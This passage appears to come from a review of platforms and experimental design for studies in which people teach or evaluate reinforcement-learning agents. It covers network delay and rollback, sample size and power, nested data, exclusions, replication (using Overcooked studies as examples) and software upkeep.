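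A small deliberate delay makes wrong guesses rarer. In Multi-User Gymnasium's *Overcooked* example, each key press takes effect three frames later, or about 100 milliseconds. The software also does not pair people whose round-trip time is above 100 milliseconds. A message between two accepted partners usually takes about 50 milliseconds, so it should normally arrive before the key press takes effect. Everyone's chef reacts a little late, but the delay is known to the experimenter and the same for all participants, which is better for an experiment than a shorter delay that varies. However, the limit excludes people with slow connections, who may live in different places from those with fast ones.

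Rollback only works if the same random seed and inputs always lead to the same result, and if the task has commands for saving and restoring its state. This rules out a physical robot and, in practice, a partner whose replies come from an outside language model, which may answer differently the second time.

Multi-User Gymnasium's *Pyodide Mode*, which runs in the browser, cannot handle tasks that depend on compiled C or C++ code, as many robot simulators do. Those tasks, and agents that need a graphics card, have to run on the server, so every input again has to travel there and back.

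McDonald and Gonzalez ran all their reported human studies on the server, including the one with Overcooked, so these studies tested neither browser execution nor rollback. In their volleyball game, they also excluded participants whose round-trip time was too long. Rollback has long been used successfully in commercial games, so it probably works here too, but the published human studies don't establish that.

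### If the agent learns during the session

The trained agents in McDonald and Gonzalez's studies didn't learn from the participants, so we have to infer from the designs what the consequences would be for agents that do. Running the agent, the task and the learning algorithm on one server has an advantage here, because a new policy can take effect at the next frame.

If the server calculates results in advance, the artificial partner's next move comes from the policy in use at that moment. If the partner then learns something new, the images already in the browser are out of date. This affects only one step in NiceWebRL, so it would rarely matter. If a platform sent several seconds of behaviour in advance, the participant would be judging mistakes from an earlier policy.

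Running the agent in the browser is harder to combine with learning. Training it there is realistic for a small model like the one TAMER used in Mountain Car, but probably too slow for a large neural network that learns from pictures. Alternatively, the server can train the agent and send the new weights to the browser. A network with a million weights is about four megabytes and takes about three seconds to download at ten megabits a second. During that time, the participant is still teaching the old policy. Researchers would have to log which version of the agent produced each move to reconstruct what the participant was judging.

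With rollback, both browsers also have to change to the new policy at the same frame. If Ana's copy changes at frame 100 and Ben's at frame 104, the agent may act differently in the two copies, which would make the games diverge. A replay has to use the weights that were in force at each frame, so the saved state must include them. If every click changes the policy immediately, a late click forces the software to undo and repeat some of the learning as well as the moves. Neural network training can also give slightly different results on different computers, so two browsers that train separately might not end up with the same agent.

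The simplest solution is to update the agent only between episodes. If episodes are as short as in the treasure game, the participant would soon see the effect of their feedback. But this would remove the quick reaction within an episode that some live experiments are meant to study, and it would work poorly for tasks with long episodes.

### Experiments that hardly depend on delay

Network delay has little effect when participants judge something that has already finished. When they compare two recorded segments, the browser can download both clips before playing them, and the answer refers to a clip rather than a moment in time. A round trip of 200 milliseconds then slightly delays the next question but doesn't change what the answer refers to. The same is true when participants rate whole episodes, or make corrections by stopping a recording and selecting the move to replace.

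Live tasks can also wait for the person to act. Frozen Lake doesn't change until the player presses a key, so a demonstration over a slow connection takes longer but contains the same moves. An experimenter studying response times should still record them in the browser.

In an online study by MacGlashan and colleagues, people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal while avoiding certain squares. After every step, the dog waited while the participant set a slider between punishment and praise, and the software recorded the setting as a number from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good at the task, depending on the participant's group, and in the third it was alright for everyone. On the first step of the third episode, the average rating was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright,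 and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

This is strong evidence that people judge a move by what the agent did before, and that tendency is one of the main reasons for running live experiments. The study needed neither a fast connection nor an agent that learns. It couldn't show how such feedback and a learning agent affect each other over time, but an experimenter could study that without a fast connection too, by keeping the pause after each step and letting the dog learn from the ratings.

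Network delay can still affect comparisons if they come from live ratings. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts a person's live ratings of an agent into comparisons between moments that are close together, because people's standards change during a session. The software must first match each rating to the right moment. When the moments are only a second or two apart, an error of 200 milliseconds could matter more than it would for two separate clips.

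## Which comparisons can be run, and with how many participants?

Accurate timing makes each answer usable, but the conclusions an experimenter can draw also depend on how many participants there are and which agents each one teaches. In an ordinary psychology experiment, only the person changes during a session, but a learning agent changes too, so two participants in the same condition soon face different agents.

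### Separate groups

In the simplest design, the experimenter assigns each participant at random to one condition. Nobody is tired or practised from an earlier condition, and the platform only has to record who is in which group. But people differ a lot in how well they teach, so small groups can differ in teaching skill by chance.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited enough participants for large experimental groups at a science museum in Amsterdam. The 561 visitors who took part trained a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros, by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. They were aged 6 to 72, and 352 were children. Up to four people at a time, usually family or friends, each trained their own agent in the same room for 15 minutes.

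The experiment compared four versions of the training interface. In the control group, participants saw a chart of their agent's scores. A second group also saw a leaderboard with the names and scores of the others in the room. The experimenters told a third group that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as the keys, and a fourth group had both the leaderboard and this instruction. All the agents actually learned only from the keys, because software could not yet interpret faces reliably enough in a busy museum.

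*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports that the leaderboard led people to give slightly more feedback (p = 0.05), but the agents' final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.30 without the instruction about faces and 0.21 with it). The 2020 article concludes that competition significantly improved learning, especially for the best agents. However, part of its analysis compares agents that usually reached the same level of the game. That level is a result of the training, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. In both accounts, the effect was barely detectable with hundreds of participants, so a study of 30 would have missed it.

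### How many people a group needs

The power of an experiment is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They measure the difference, d, in standard deviations, which describe how much individual results vary. If the success rates of agents trained by different people have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a d of 0.5 is a difference of 10 points. For two separate groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people per group is approximately

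n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Cohen, in *A Power Primer*, gives the exact numbers:

| Difference | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 393 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 64 |
| Large | 0.8 | 26 |

Most experiments with learning agents have too few participants to detect anything but large differences. The 50 participants in the CREW study by Zhang and colleagues would have been slightly too few to detect even a large difference if they had been split into two groups. Carvalho and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people one of three language models as an assistant in a puzzle game. With ten people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The study is therefore too small to be more than a demonstration of their platform, which is how they present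 it.

Even assuming a medium difference may be too optimistic. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends planning for a d of 0.4, the average in large replication projects in psychology, which requires 100 people per group. Researchers often run a small pilot study to estimate d, but Brysbaert considers pilots nearly worthless for this purpose because results from small samples vary so widely. For example, in studies with about 20 participants that test whether older adults know more words than younger ones, the results can range from 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old. A pilot is still a good way to check whether participants understand the instructions.

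Adding a third condition takes more participants than one extra group of the same size. If the third condition is expected to match one of the other two, each of the three groups needs 145 people, according to Brysbaert's simulations, because the experimenter now has several comparisons to get right.

### Each person tries every condition

If every participant tries both conditions, the experimenter can compare each person with themselves, and a generally good teacher no longer gives one condition an advantage. How much this helps depends on the correlation between a person's two results. The total number of people is roughly the size of one separate group multiplied by 1 minus the correlation, plus one or two. For a medium difference, this gives:

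| Design | Correlation | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | – | 128 |
| Everyone tries both | 0 | 65 |
| Everyone tries both | 0.5 | 34 |
| Everyone tries both | 0.76 | 17 |

The correlation is likely to be lower with a live learner than with a frozen agent, because a participant who trains two new agents may be lucky with one and unlucky with the other.

When each participant tries both conditions, the main danger is that the first affects the second. Participants get better at the game, learn what the agent responds to, and become tired or bored. A platform can randomise the order so that each condition comes first equally often, but this balances the effects only if they are the same in both orders. Suppose one agent learns quickly and the other slowly. People who start with the quick one may lose patience with the slow one, and people who start with the slow one may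 be pleasantly surprised by the quick one, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The experimenter can check for this by looking only at each participant's first condition, but this means comparing small separate groups.

Frozen agents suit this design because they need no training time. In *ZSC-Eval* (2023), 145 people played Overcooked with seven artificial partners in each of two kitchens. Each of the 14 rounds took about a minute. The experimenters randomised the order of kitchens and partners, and identified the partners by colour so that nobody knew which algorithm they were playing with. If each round had involved ten minutes of teaching, a session would have lasted more than two hours.

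### When participants prefer the partner that does worse

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) used NiceWebRL for a similar study in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, CEC, trains an agent to cook with a copy of itself in a huge variety of kitchens. Its strongest competitor, E3T, trains in a single kitchen with a partner that sometimes moves at random. The experimenters recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned 40 to each of two kitchens. Everyone played a round with each type of partner, in random order, and rated that partner straight afterwards. The agents had already finished training, so the participants played with them but did not teach them.

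Teams with E3T succeeded more often, but participants gave CEC better ratings, so which agent came out ahead depended on the measure. Participants found CEC more adaptive and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less. E3T also had an advantage in the comparison of success, because it had trained in the test kitchens and CEC had not. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's adaptiveness may have lowered its score, since a partner that follows a person's bad plan will deliver fewer soups.

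The seven rating questions all favoured CEC, but they aren't seven separate pieces of evidence, because the answers were closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently questions measure the same thing, was 0.87). Someone who enjoyed a round probably gave good marks on every question. People can also rate a partner highly for being predictable. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an agent with a fixed strategy that people could easily work around by moving in the opposite direction. These people may have given the agent credit for teamwork that was mostly their own.

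Participants' opinions of their partners often agree with the scores. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people each made ten comparisons between two kinds of partner, and their preferences matched performance. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a successor to CEC that trains with varied partners as well as varied kitchens. In a test with 73 participants, this successor had the best scores, and participants rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than its competitors.

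The same conflict could arise in teaching, where the feedback type that trains the best agent may also be the most tiring to give. An experimenter should therefore choose the main outcome before collecting data, because otherwise it is too easy to report whichever measure favours the new method.

### Five agents from one teacher

Because training depends partly on luck, an experimenter may ask each participant to train several agents. The extra agents make the estimate for that person more reliable, but they all reflect the same person's habits, so it is a mistake to count them as independent observations. *Data analysis in medical education research* criticises a study that made a similar mistake. Six doctors each interpreted eight electrocardiograms, and the researchers analysed the results as a sample of 48, although the number of independent observations was somewhere between six and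 48.

Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, measure this overlap with the intracluster correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person)

Suppose 12 people train five agents each, and the variance between people equals the variance among the agents of one person. If both variances are 1, the ICC is 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average result, is then

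- √((1 + 1)/60) = 0.18 if the experimenter treats the 60 runs as independent
- √(1/12 + 1/60) = 0.32 if the experimenter takes the 12 teachers into account

The first figure is too small by a factor of 1.7. If there were no real difference between two such groups, an experimenter who used this figure to compare them would still find a "significant" difference about 25% of the time, instead of 5%.

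The extra agents still add some information, since the 60 runs are as informative as 20 people who train one agent each. But even if each of the 12 people trained an unlimited number of agents, the results would only be as informative as those from 24 people with one agent each. After each person has trained a few agents, recruiting someone new helps more than having the same people train more.

The simplest correct analysis is to average the results of each person's five agents and compare the averages. Aarts and colleagues prefer a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between and within people together. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) shows that the two methods are mathematically equivalent if everyone contributes the same number of results. The multilevel model is more useful when some participants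 leave early. It also helps when each person trains several agents in both conditions, because the effect of a condition may vary from person to person. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues, ignoring this variation raised the false positive rate to as much as 20% to 50%.

The museum study has a similar problem. Members of a family competed on one leaderboard, so one person's success could change how the others trained. The 561 participants therefore provide fewer than 561 independent observations.

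The problem also remains when the agents are frozen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each game, so each agent met about nine of the 73 participants. Adding a thousand participants would have made the measurements of those eight agents very precise, but would have provided little information about how a ninth agent trained the same way would perform. Researchers therefore need many agents as well as many participants to compare training methods.

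### A personal agent over two weeks

When training takes too long for participants to wait, the agents can be trained between two visits, as in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025). On the first visit, 33 master's students in computer science compared four-second clips of a website changing its layout, font size, colours and menus. A sorting algorithm chose the pairs, so ranking the 64 clips took an average of 253 answers per person instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair.

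Over three days, the experimenters trained a separate agent for each student. The reward combined the student's own preferences with a general model of what keeps users engaged. On the second visit, each student used two websites, one offering courses and the other trips. The student's agent adapted one website, while the other stayed fixed. The experimenters balanced which website was adapted and the order in which students used them.

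Average satisfaction was 6.90 out of 10 with the adaptive website and 5.93 with the fixed one, and average engagement was 3.41 and 3.18 out of 5. Both differences were significant. The correlation between a person's two scores was 0.76 for satisfaction and 0.55 for engagement, which explains why 33 people could be enough to detect these differences. But the scores come from questionnaires, and some people give high marks to everything. The scores of two agents trained by the same person may be much less correlated.

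These students preferred the adaptive websites to the fixed ones, but the study can't show that the personal training was the reason. An agent trained on another student's answers might have done just as well. A third condition, in which each student tried someone else's agent, would have tested this directly. The group's earlier experiment used a single model trained on the experimenter's preferences and found no significant benefit, but comparing two experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing conditions within one.

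Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues also conclude that the first website didn't affect ratings of the second, because the four groups, which saw the websites in different orders, did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence because each group had only about eight people. One group rated its websites 0.88 points higher than another did, a difference nearly as large as the benefit of the adaptive website.

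Studies with repeated sessions can reveal whether people's enthusiasm or standards change once the novelty has worn off. Li and colleagues mention a study in which a robot tutor learned from the facial expressions of 34 preschool children over two months. Longer studies lose more participants. If 30% drop out, an experiment that needs 64 people per group at the end has to start with 92 per group. The platform must also recognise returning participants and restore each person's agent to the state it was in when they left. HIPPO Gym deletes each participant's server after the session, so the researcher's code would have to save the agent first.

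### Replaying feedback to a second learner

An experimenter can find out which aspect of the feedback matters by training a second agent on a recording of the first session and changing only the feedback. Li and colleagues did this with the Mario recordings. In one version, they made each key press positive or negative at random. In another, a neural network trained on other participants' faces predicted the sign from a video of the participant's face.

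For participants who had both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, the network predicted the sign correctly 78% of the time. Agents trained on its predictions reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the true signs. In the other three conditions, the network was correct 66% to 73% of the time, and the agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random signs. None of these comparisons required new participants at the museum.

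This method's weakness is that the second agent can't act for itself. Even if it would have jumped where the first agent ran, the recording still shows the first agent running. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore differ from those an agent would get by learning from faces in a live session.

Psychologists use a stricter version called a yoked control, in which the second agent chooses its own actions but receives the first agent's feedback at the original times. If a participant in Frozen Lake clicked "good" after 12 seconds, the second agent gets the same praise after 12 seconds, whatever it has just done, so both agents receive equal amounts of praise and criticism. If the second agent learns just as well, it made no difference what the participant was responding to. This design needs a complete log of states, actions, feedback and times, and code that can feed the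 log to a new agent.

### Several teachers for one agent, and expert teachers

An experiment with several teachers can show whether a group trains a better agent than an individual. Li and colleagues describe an early example, Cobot, a program that learned what to say in an online text world from the rewards and punishments of many users. Teachers may contradict each other, or make less effort because they expect someone else to answer. The platform needs to keep the teachers synchronised and record who gave each piece of feedback.

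A design in which several people teach each agent needs the most participants, because each agent counts as one result, even if 50 people taught it. With four teachers per agent, detecting a medium difference between two conditions would take 128 agents and 512 people.

Experts are the best participants for questions about skilled judgment, but open recruitment brings in few of them. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 70 of the 130 participants had never played Overcooked and only 7 called themselves experts. At that rate, filling two groups of 64 experts would take about 2,400 recruits. It makes more sense for a few experts to try every condition. They should not know which method is which, particularly if they are RL researchers who could recognise an algorithm from its behaviour. People who are skilled at the task may also not be good at teaching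 it.

### Which platforms suit which designs

The table lists platforms whose design suits each kind of experiment. HIPPO Gym, SHARPIE and CREW can also run frozen agents.

| Design | With a live learner | With frozen agents or recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | HIPPO Gym, SHARPIE, CREW | NiceWebRL, Multi-User Gymnasium, RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF |
| Each person tries every condition | HIPPO Gym, SHARPIE, CREW | NiceWebRL, Multi-User Gymnasium, RLHF-Blender |
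| Feedback replayed to a second learner | SHARPIE, with extra code for the replay | RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF |
| Sessions over several weeks | HIPPO Gym, SHARPIE or CREW, if the researcher saves each agent | RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF |
| Several teachers for one agent | SHARPIE | RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF |
| Expert teachers | HIPPO Gym, SHARPIE, CREW | any of the above |

Apart from the CREW study, the middle column mostly lists studies that could be run. SHARPIE is the only platform listed for several teachers of a live agent, and it is still unproven with people. Replays and repeated sessions are easier with recordings because the clips stay the same. Several teachers can also judge recordings without being online at the same time.

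### Attention, exclusions and pay

Some participants produce unusable data, as 7 of 152 did in *ZSC-Eval*. Li and colleagues excluded 63 of 561. Five lacked parental consent, three had never played Super Mario Bros, one had a connection problem and one left after five minutes. The other 53 misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and alternated rapidly between praise and criticism.

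Excluding participants can bias a comparison if the condition itself causes the exclusions. A confusing interface may lead the worst teachers to click at random, and removing them makes the interface look better than it is. Experimenters should therefore set the exclusion rules in advance and report the exclusions for each condition.

In a study with comparisons, the experimenter can check attention by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as an agent that reaches the goal and one that falls into a hole. The pass mark should allow for slips. If attentive people press the wrong key one time in ten, 65% of them will fail a test that requires all ten checks to be right. With a pass mark of eight, 93% of them pass, as do about 5% of people who click at random. Pairs on which reasonable people disagree are unsuitable, because the experimenter would be excluding participants for their opinions.

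Workload questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index help explain why attention drops. If participants try every condition, they should fill one in after each, and the analysis should account for the order, since the last condition will usually feel the most tiring.

Participants' pay is a small part of the cost of most studies. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each participant received $11 for a session with a median length of 34 minutes, or about $19 an hour. At $11 each, two groups of 64 would cost about $1,400 and two groups of 393 about $8,600. A flat fee gives people less reason to rush than payment per answer.

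### Are the participants people?

Attention checks catch careless people but no longer reliably catch language models. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

Fake answers from programs are probably a greater risk in comparisons of recorded clips than in live games, where a program would have to react within a fraction of a second. These answers may also be hard to notice, because they could be more consistent than real ones. An experimenter who recruited people to test whether results with simulated teachers hold for humans might then unknowingly compare one kind of simulated teacher with another. Testing in person, as in the museum and in the laboratory study by Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues, avoids this but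 makes large samples harder to get.

### Where consent limits the design

Some designs require participants to believe something false. The museum visitors thought the agent could learn from their faces, and the teachers in the voice study by Knierim and colleagues thought a robot was listening. Ethics boards may allow this if the risk is low and the experimenters tell participants the truth in a debriefing, as Li and colleagues did. A yoked control raises the same issue if participants see the second agent and believe it is responding to them.

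Participants can also leave whenever they want, so an experimenter can't guarantee that everyone teaches for the same length of time. Studies over several weeks have to link each person's sessions, which conflicts with complete anonymity. A random code can link the sessions without a name, but someone has to make sure the participant still has the code at the next visit.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange when an agent has learned from the participant, because deleting the person's answers from the log doesn't remove their influence on the agent's policy. The experimenter can discard an agent that only this person taught, but would have to retrain a shared agent without the person's answers. If the agent was learning while people taught it, retraining still wouldn't remove the person's influence completely, because the other teachers were responding to behaviour that this person had helped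 to shape.

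## Can another laboratory repeat the experiment?

Even a well-designed experiment can go wrong because of a bug in the software or an unusual group of participants. Other researchers can find such problems by reanalysing the saved data, rerunning the original software with new participants, or rebuilding the experiment with different software to see whether the conclusion holds.

### Reanalyse, rerun or rebuild

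Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had 60 people from Mechanical Turk play Overcooked with one of three agents. Two had practised only with other artificial agents. The third had practised with a program that imitated human players, and teams with this agent scored higher.

A reanalysis of this study would start with the exclusions. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games because the recording was faulty or the participant made no real effort to cook and mostly got in the agent's way. After the exclusions, the third agent was significantly better than an agent that had trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01). When they put the uncooperative games back, the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.06). A reanalysis costs almost no money and can show how much such choices matter, but not whether new participants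 would behave the same way.

A rerun tests whether a second laboratory can get the same result with the original software and agents. A different result must come from the participants, the way the second laboratory ran the sessions, or chance. In a rebuild, the second laboratory also replaces the software and usually trains its own agents. If a rebuild gives the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on a detail of one program. If the result differs, the cause is hard to find because so much has changed, so it makes sense to try a rerun first, while the original software still works.

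A repetition can also miss the 5% significance threshold by chance. Suppose the true difference equals the one measured in the first study, and the second study has the same number of participants. If the first study found p = 0.01, the second has roughly a 70% chance of a significant result. If the first found p = 0.06, the chance is slightly under 50%. Researchers should therefore compare the two measured differences and their margins of error, rather than count a non-significant result as a failure.

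### What the first laboratory has to publish

For a reanalysis, the second laboratory needs the analysis code and the raw data, including data from excluded participants. For a rerun, it needs everything in the table below. For a rebuild, it needs an exact description of everything in the table except the original weights and seeds.

| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Task version and settings | In the game that Carroll and colleagues used, a soup cooks for 20 steps and a round lasts 400. Changing either number changes the scores. |
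| Agent weights | Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the study with people and did not rerun it. Training with the published settings therefore produces slightly different agents. |
| Random seeds | In Frozen Lake, the seed determines which way the player slides. |
| Exact queries and their order | Some pairs of clips are much harder to judge than others, and people's standards may change as they go. |
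| Timing | The frame rate and network delay affect which move a click seems to refer to. |
| Instructions | Carroll and colleagues told participants that their partner was an AI, and suspect that some people therefore tested its limits instead of cooking. |
| Recruitment rules | The website, the pay and the entry requirements affect who takes part. |
| Exclusion rules | They can decide whether a difference is significant, as they did in this study. |

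### When the agent learns from the participant

All participants see the same agent if it is frozen, and a second laboratory can load it from the same file. If the agent learns during the session, each participant's feedback changes what that participant sees next.

Suppose two people teach identical copies of an agent in Frozen Lake, with the same random seed. On the square beside the hole, both agents press "left" and walk into the edge of the board. One person thinks this is a mistake and clicks "bad", while the other knows the ice is slippery and clicks "good". The agents may now choose different moves, and the two people would then be judging different behaviour. Forty clicks of "good" or "bad" can form about a trillion different sequences (2⁴⁰), even ignoring their timing.

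The first laboratory can't give the second a list of queries to show, as it could with recorded clips, but it can publish the agent's starting weights, the learning algorithm and the rule for choosing what to show. The second laboratory can then check whether its participants get similar results on average, though no individual session will be the same.

Small differences between the laboratories can also grow during a session. Suppose the second laboratory's instructions make people slightly stricter. A frozen agent would behave the same and receive slightly lower ratings, but a learning agent might stop making some of its good moves and then receive even lower ratings.

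If the results differ, the laboratories can look for the cause by showing both groups of participants the same recordings. If the groups rate the recordings differently, the participants or the instructions are probably responsible. If the ratings match, the laboratories can check the software next. The second laboratory can replay the logged feedback to the learning algorithm at the original steps and see whether this produces the original agent.

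For this check, the first laboratory has to save the agent's weights during the session. If the agent is a network with a million weights and updates once a second for ten minutes, saving every version takes 2.4 gigabytes per participant, while saving one version a minute takes 40 megabytes. The check can then restart from each saved version, so tiny differences between computers don't add up over the whole session.

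### An Overcooked kitchen, rebuilt

McDonald and Gonzalez rebuilt Cramped Room, one of the five kitchens in the 2019 study, with their own software. They trained a new agent by having it play with copies of itself. Through Mechanical Turk, they recruited 29 people to cook with this agent and 40 people to cook in pairs. Each participant kept the same partner for all 20 rounds. The researchers excluded participants who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time or left the web page for 90% of a round, which left 23 people who cooked with the agent and 36 who cooked in pairs.

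The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per round with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with a person. Carroll and colleagues had found the same pattern, so it holds for a new agent, new software and new participants. But the result is easy to repeat, because a person who has just learned the controls will usually be slower than a trained agent.

The main finding in 2019 was that an agent cooperates better with people if it has trained with a model of human play. McDonald and Gonzalez did not test this finding because they had no such agent. They present their study as a demonstration of their software, for which one agent and one kitchen are enough.

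McDonald and Gonzalez also report that the scores of teams with an AI partner did not change significantly over the 20 rounds, which they call consistent with the 2019 study. It is unclear which result they mean. In that study, Carroll and colleagues do not report whether scores changed over repeated rounds, and their participants played the five kitchens in a fixed order, so any effect of practice would be mixed up with the differences between kitchens. They do describe people learning to work around an agent's habits during a game. In the newer study, people with an AI partner also changed their behaviour, delivering a growing share of the dishes themselves.

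The human pairs in the newer study improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez think people with an AI partner also kept learning, but that their learning hardly affected the score because the agent could do most of the task alone. They recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

The two studies also differed in what participants knew about their partner. McDonald and Gonzalez had people who were paired with an AI wait 5 to 25 seconds in a simulated waiting room, as if the software were looking for another player, and later asked them whether their partner had been a human or an AI. This may have discouraged the kind of testing that spoiled games in 2019, but the difference could also affect the scores.

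The agent in McDonald and Gonzalez's study didn't learn during the experiment, so the study doesn't show that an experiment in which people teach an agent can be repeated. According to the documentation *Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG)*, researchers train the agent elsewhere and load the finished policy into the platform. McDonald and Gonzalez have published their data and scripts, so other laboratories can at least reanalyse or rerun their study.

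Among live teaching experiments, the CREW study comes closest to a repetition, because the method from the original Deep TAMER study again did well in bowling. Zhang and colleagues used a modified algorithm and their own platform, so they only partly rebuilt the original experiment. Other results with human teachers, such as those in Qbert, have changed from one study to the next.

### What happens to the software

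Another laboratory can rerun an experiment only if the original software still works. McDonald and Gonzalez report that CrowdPlay, the platform for collecting demonstrations, has not been maintained since it was retired in 2025. Farama Foundation's *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset* was still online in March 2026, however, and offers over 300 hours of people playing Atari games, some of them with a human or AI partner.

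The original training code for Overcooked is also becoming outdated. HumanCompatibleAI, the GitHub account that hosts it, recommends it only for reproducing the 2019 results. HumanCompatibleAI warns that the code needs particular old versions of other programs and mostly doesn't work with newer ones. This makes new research harder but matters less for a rerun, which should use the old versions anyway.

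The developers of *SHARPIE* write that earlier platforms for experiments with people "have suffered from support challenges". Public records give a mixed picture of the platforms:

- HIPPO Gym shows little activity. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / IRLL / HIPPO_Gym issue stats* lists no bug reports or proposed code changes in the year to about January 2025. One person had submitted 16 of the 18 reports in the project's history. In November 2026, the download page *HippoGym* still offered a pre-release version that "may not be stable for production use".
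- APReL's developers last changed the original code on 16 December 2023, according to a list from late 2024, Code Maven's *Stanford-ILIAD*. The USC Lira Lab, a robotics laboratory that gives Bıyık as its contact, has a separate copy that works with Gymnasium.
- RLHF-Blender was still in "preview mode" in November 2024. Metz and colleagues warned that it might contain bugs and might not run immediately on every computer.
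- NiceWebRL's code last changed on 13 July 2025, in a record from the same day. The installation command that Carvalho and colleagues give fetches the newest code, so a laboratory that wants others to repeat its study has to note exactly which version it used.
- SHARPIE was "under active development" in August 2026, according to the documentation of SHARPIE.
- MUG had reached version 0.1.2 by May 2026, as the download page *Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG)* shows.

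Some of these records are old, and the developers may have done more work since. A project without recent updates may also be finished. But software that nobody updates tends to stop working as the programs around it change. The web page that HIPPO Gym shows to participants relies on 1,622 other software packages, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / IRLL / HIPPO_Gym_FrontEnd_React*. If a laboratory always installed the newest version of each package, and each had a one in a thousand chance per year of a change that breaks the page, the chance of at least one such change within a year would be about 80%.

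A laboratory can avoid most of this risk by saving a complete copy of the software, including every package, in a form that another computer can run. For HIPPO Gym, the copy should include the participants' web page, because Taylor's laboratory hosts that page and could change it or take it offline. Another laboratory can then rerun the experiment even if nobody maintains the platform, but new experiments still depend on maintenance because they may need new tasks, support for current browsers and security updates.

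### One shared platform or many small tools

*SHARPIE* is intended to become a standard platform for experiments with people, as Gymnasium is for simulated tasks. A shared platform would make it easier to compare and combine different ways of involving people. If one laboratory found and fixed a timing error, every other laboratory would benefit. *SHARPIE* also notes that restarting a large study after losing data can be costly or practically impossible, which is a good reason to use storage that many others have already tested.

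But a shared platform also spreads its errors. If it always matched clicks to the wrong move, every experiment on it would have the same fault, and rerunning one there would reproduce the faulty result. Only rebuilding the experiment with other software would be likely to expose the fault.

Building one platform that does everything is also hard. McDonald and Gonzalez say that SHARPIE supports more kinds of interaction than MUG but doesn't solve delay in fast games with several people. MUG was designed for such games, but it has no text chat and no built-in way to collect demonstrations or preferences. A laboratory that needed both fast play and chat would have to extend one of the two.

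Alternatively, each laboratory can write a small tool for its own experiment and publish the complete logs. OpenAI released a system for learning from human comparisons, with a web page for the participants, in under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. A second laboratory could read all of that in a day. Steinkamp (2025) describes rewardGym, a tool for experiments in cognitive science that saves its data in BIDS, the standard format in neuroimaging. Other laboratories can therefore read the data with software they already have.

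Small tools become outdated too. One independent implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method needs TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library with limited support, according to SourcePulse's *learning-from-human-preferences*. The implementation also leaves out the original way of choosing clips by comparing several reward models. A laboratory that used it would therefore ask people different questions from the original, and might mistake the effect of those questions for a difference between participants.

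Gymnasium's success with a few shared commands suggests that laboratories could agree on what a log must contain and how to store it, while still using whatever software suits their experiments. The four fields in RLHF-Blender's format would be a reasonable start for recording feedback, but a log for live experiments would also need the task version, the agent's weights and the frame on the participant's screen at each click.

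### If AI writes the code

The strongest practical argument for a shared platform has been that laboratories don't have to build everything again for each study. AI coding tools weaken this argument because they can quickly write a program as short as OpenAI's. *SHARPIE* also saves less work for a laboratory that can generate a thousand lines of code with little effort.

Line counts measure the amount of code, but writing it is only part of the work. A laboratory also has to test the program on slow connections, protect participants' data, and check that each click is matched to the right move. An error of a few frames produces no warning, so a program can appear to work while it trains the agent on the wrong moves. A platform that other laboratories have used for years has probably had more of these errors fixed than a new one.

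A laboratory that rebuilds a task can test its version against published logs by feeding in the recorded actions and random seeds and checking that every state and reward matches the original. The recorded Overcooked games that HumanCompatibleAI provides could be used this way. The laboratory can then use a simulated teacher whose answers are known to be correct to test whether the new program passes feedback to the learner properly, much as Freire and colleagues did with their tiny tasks.

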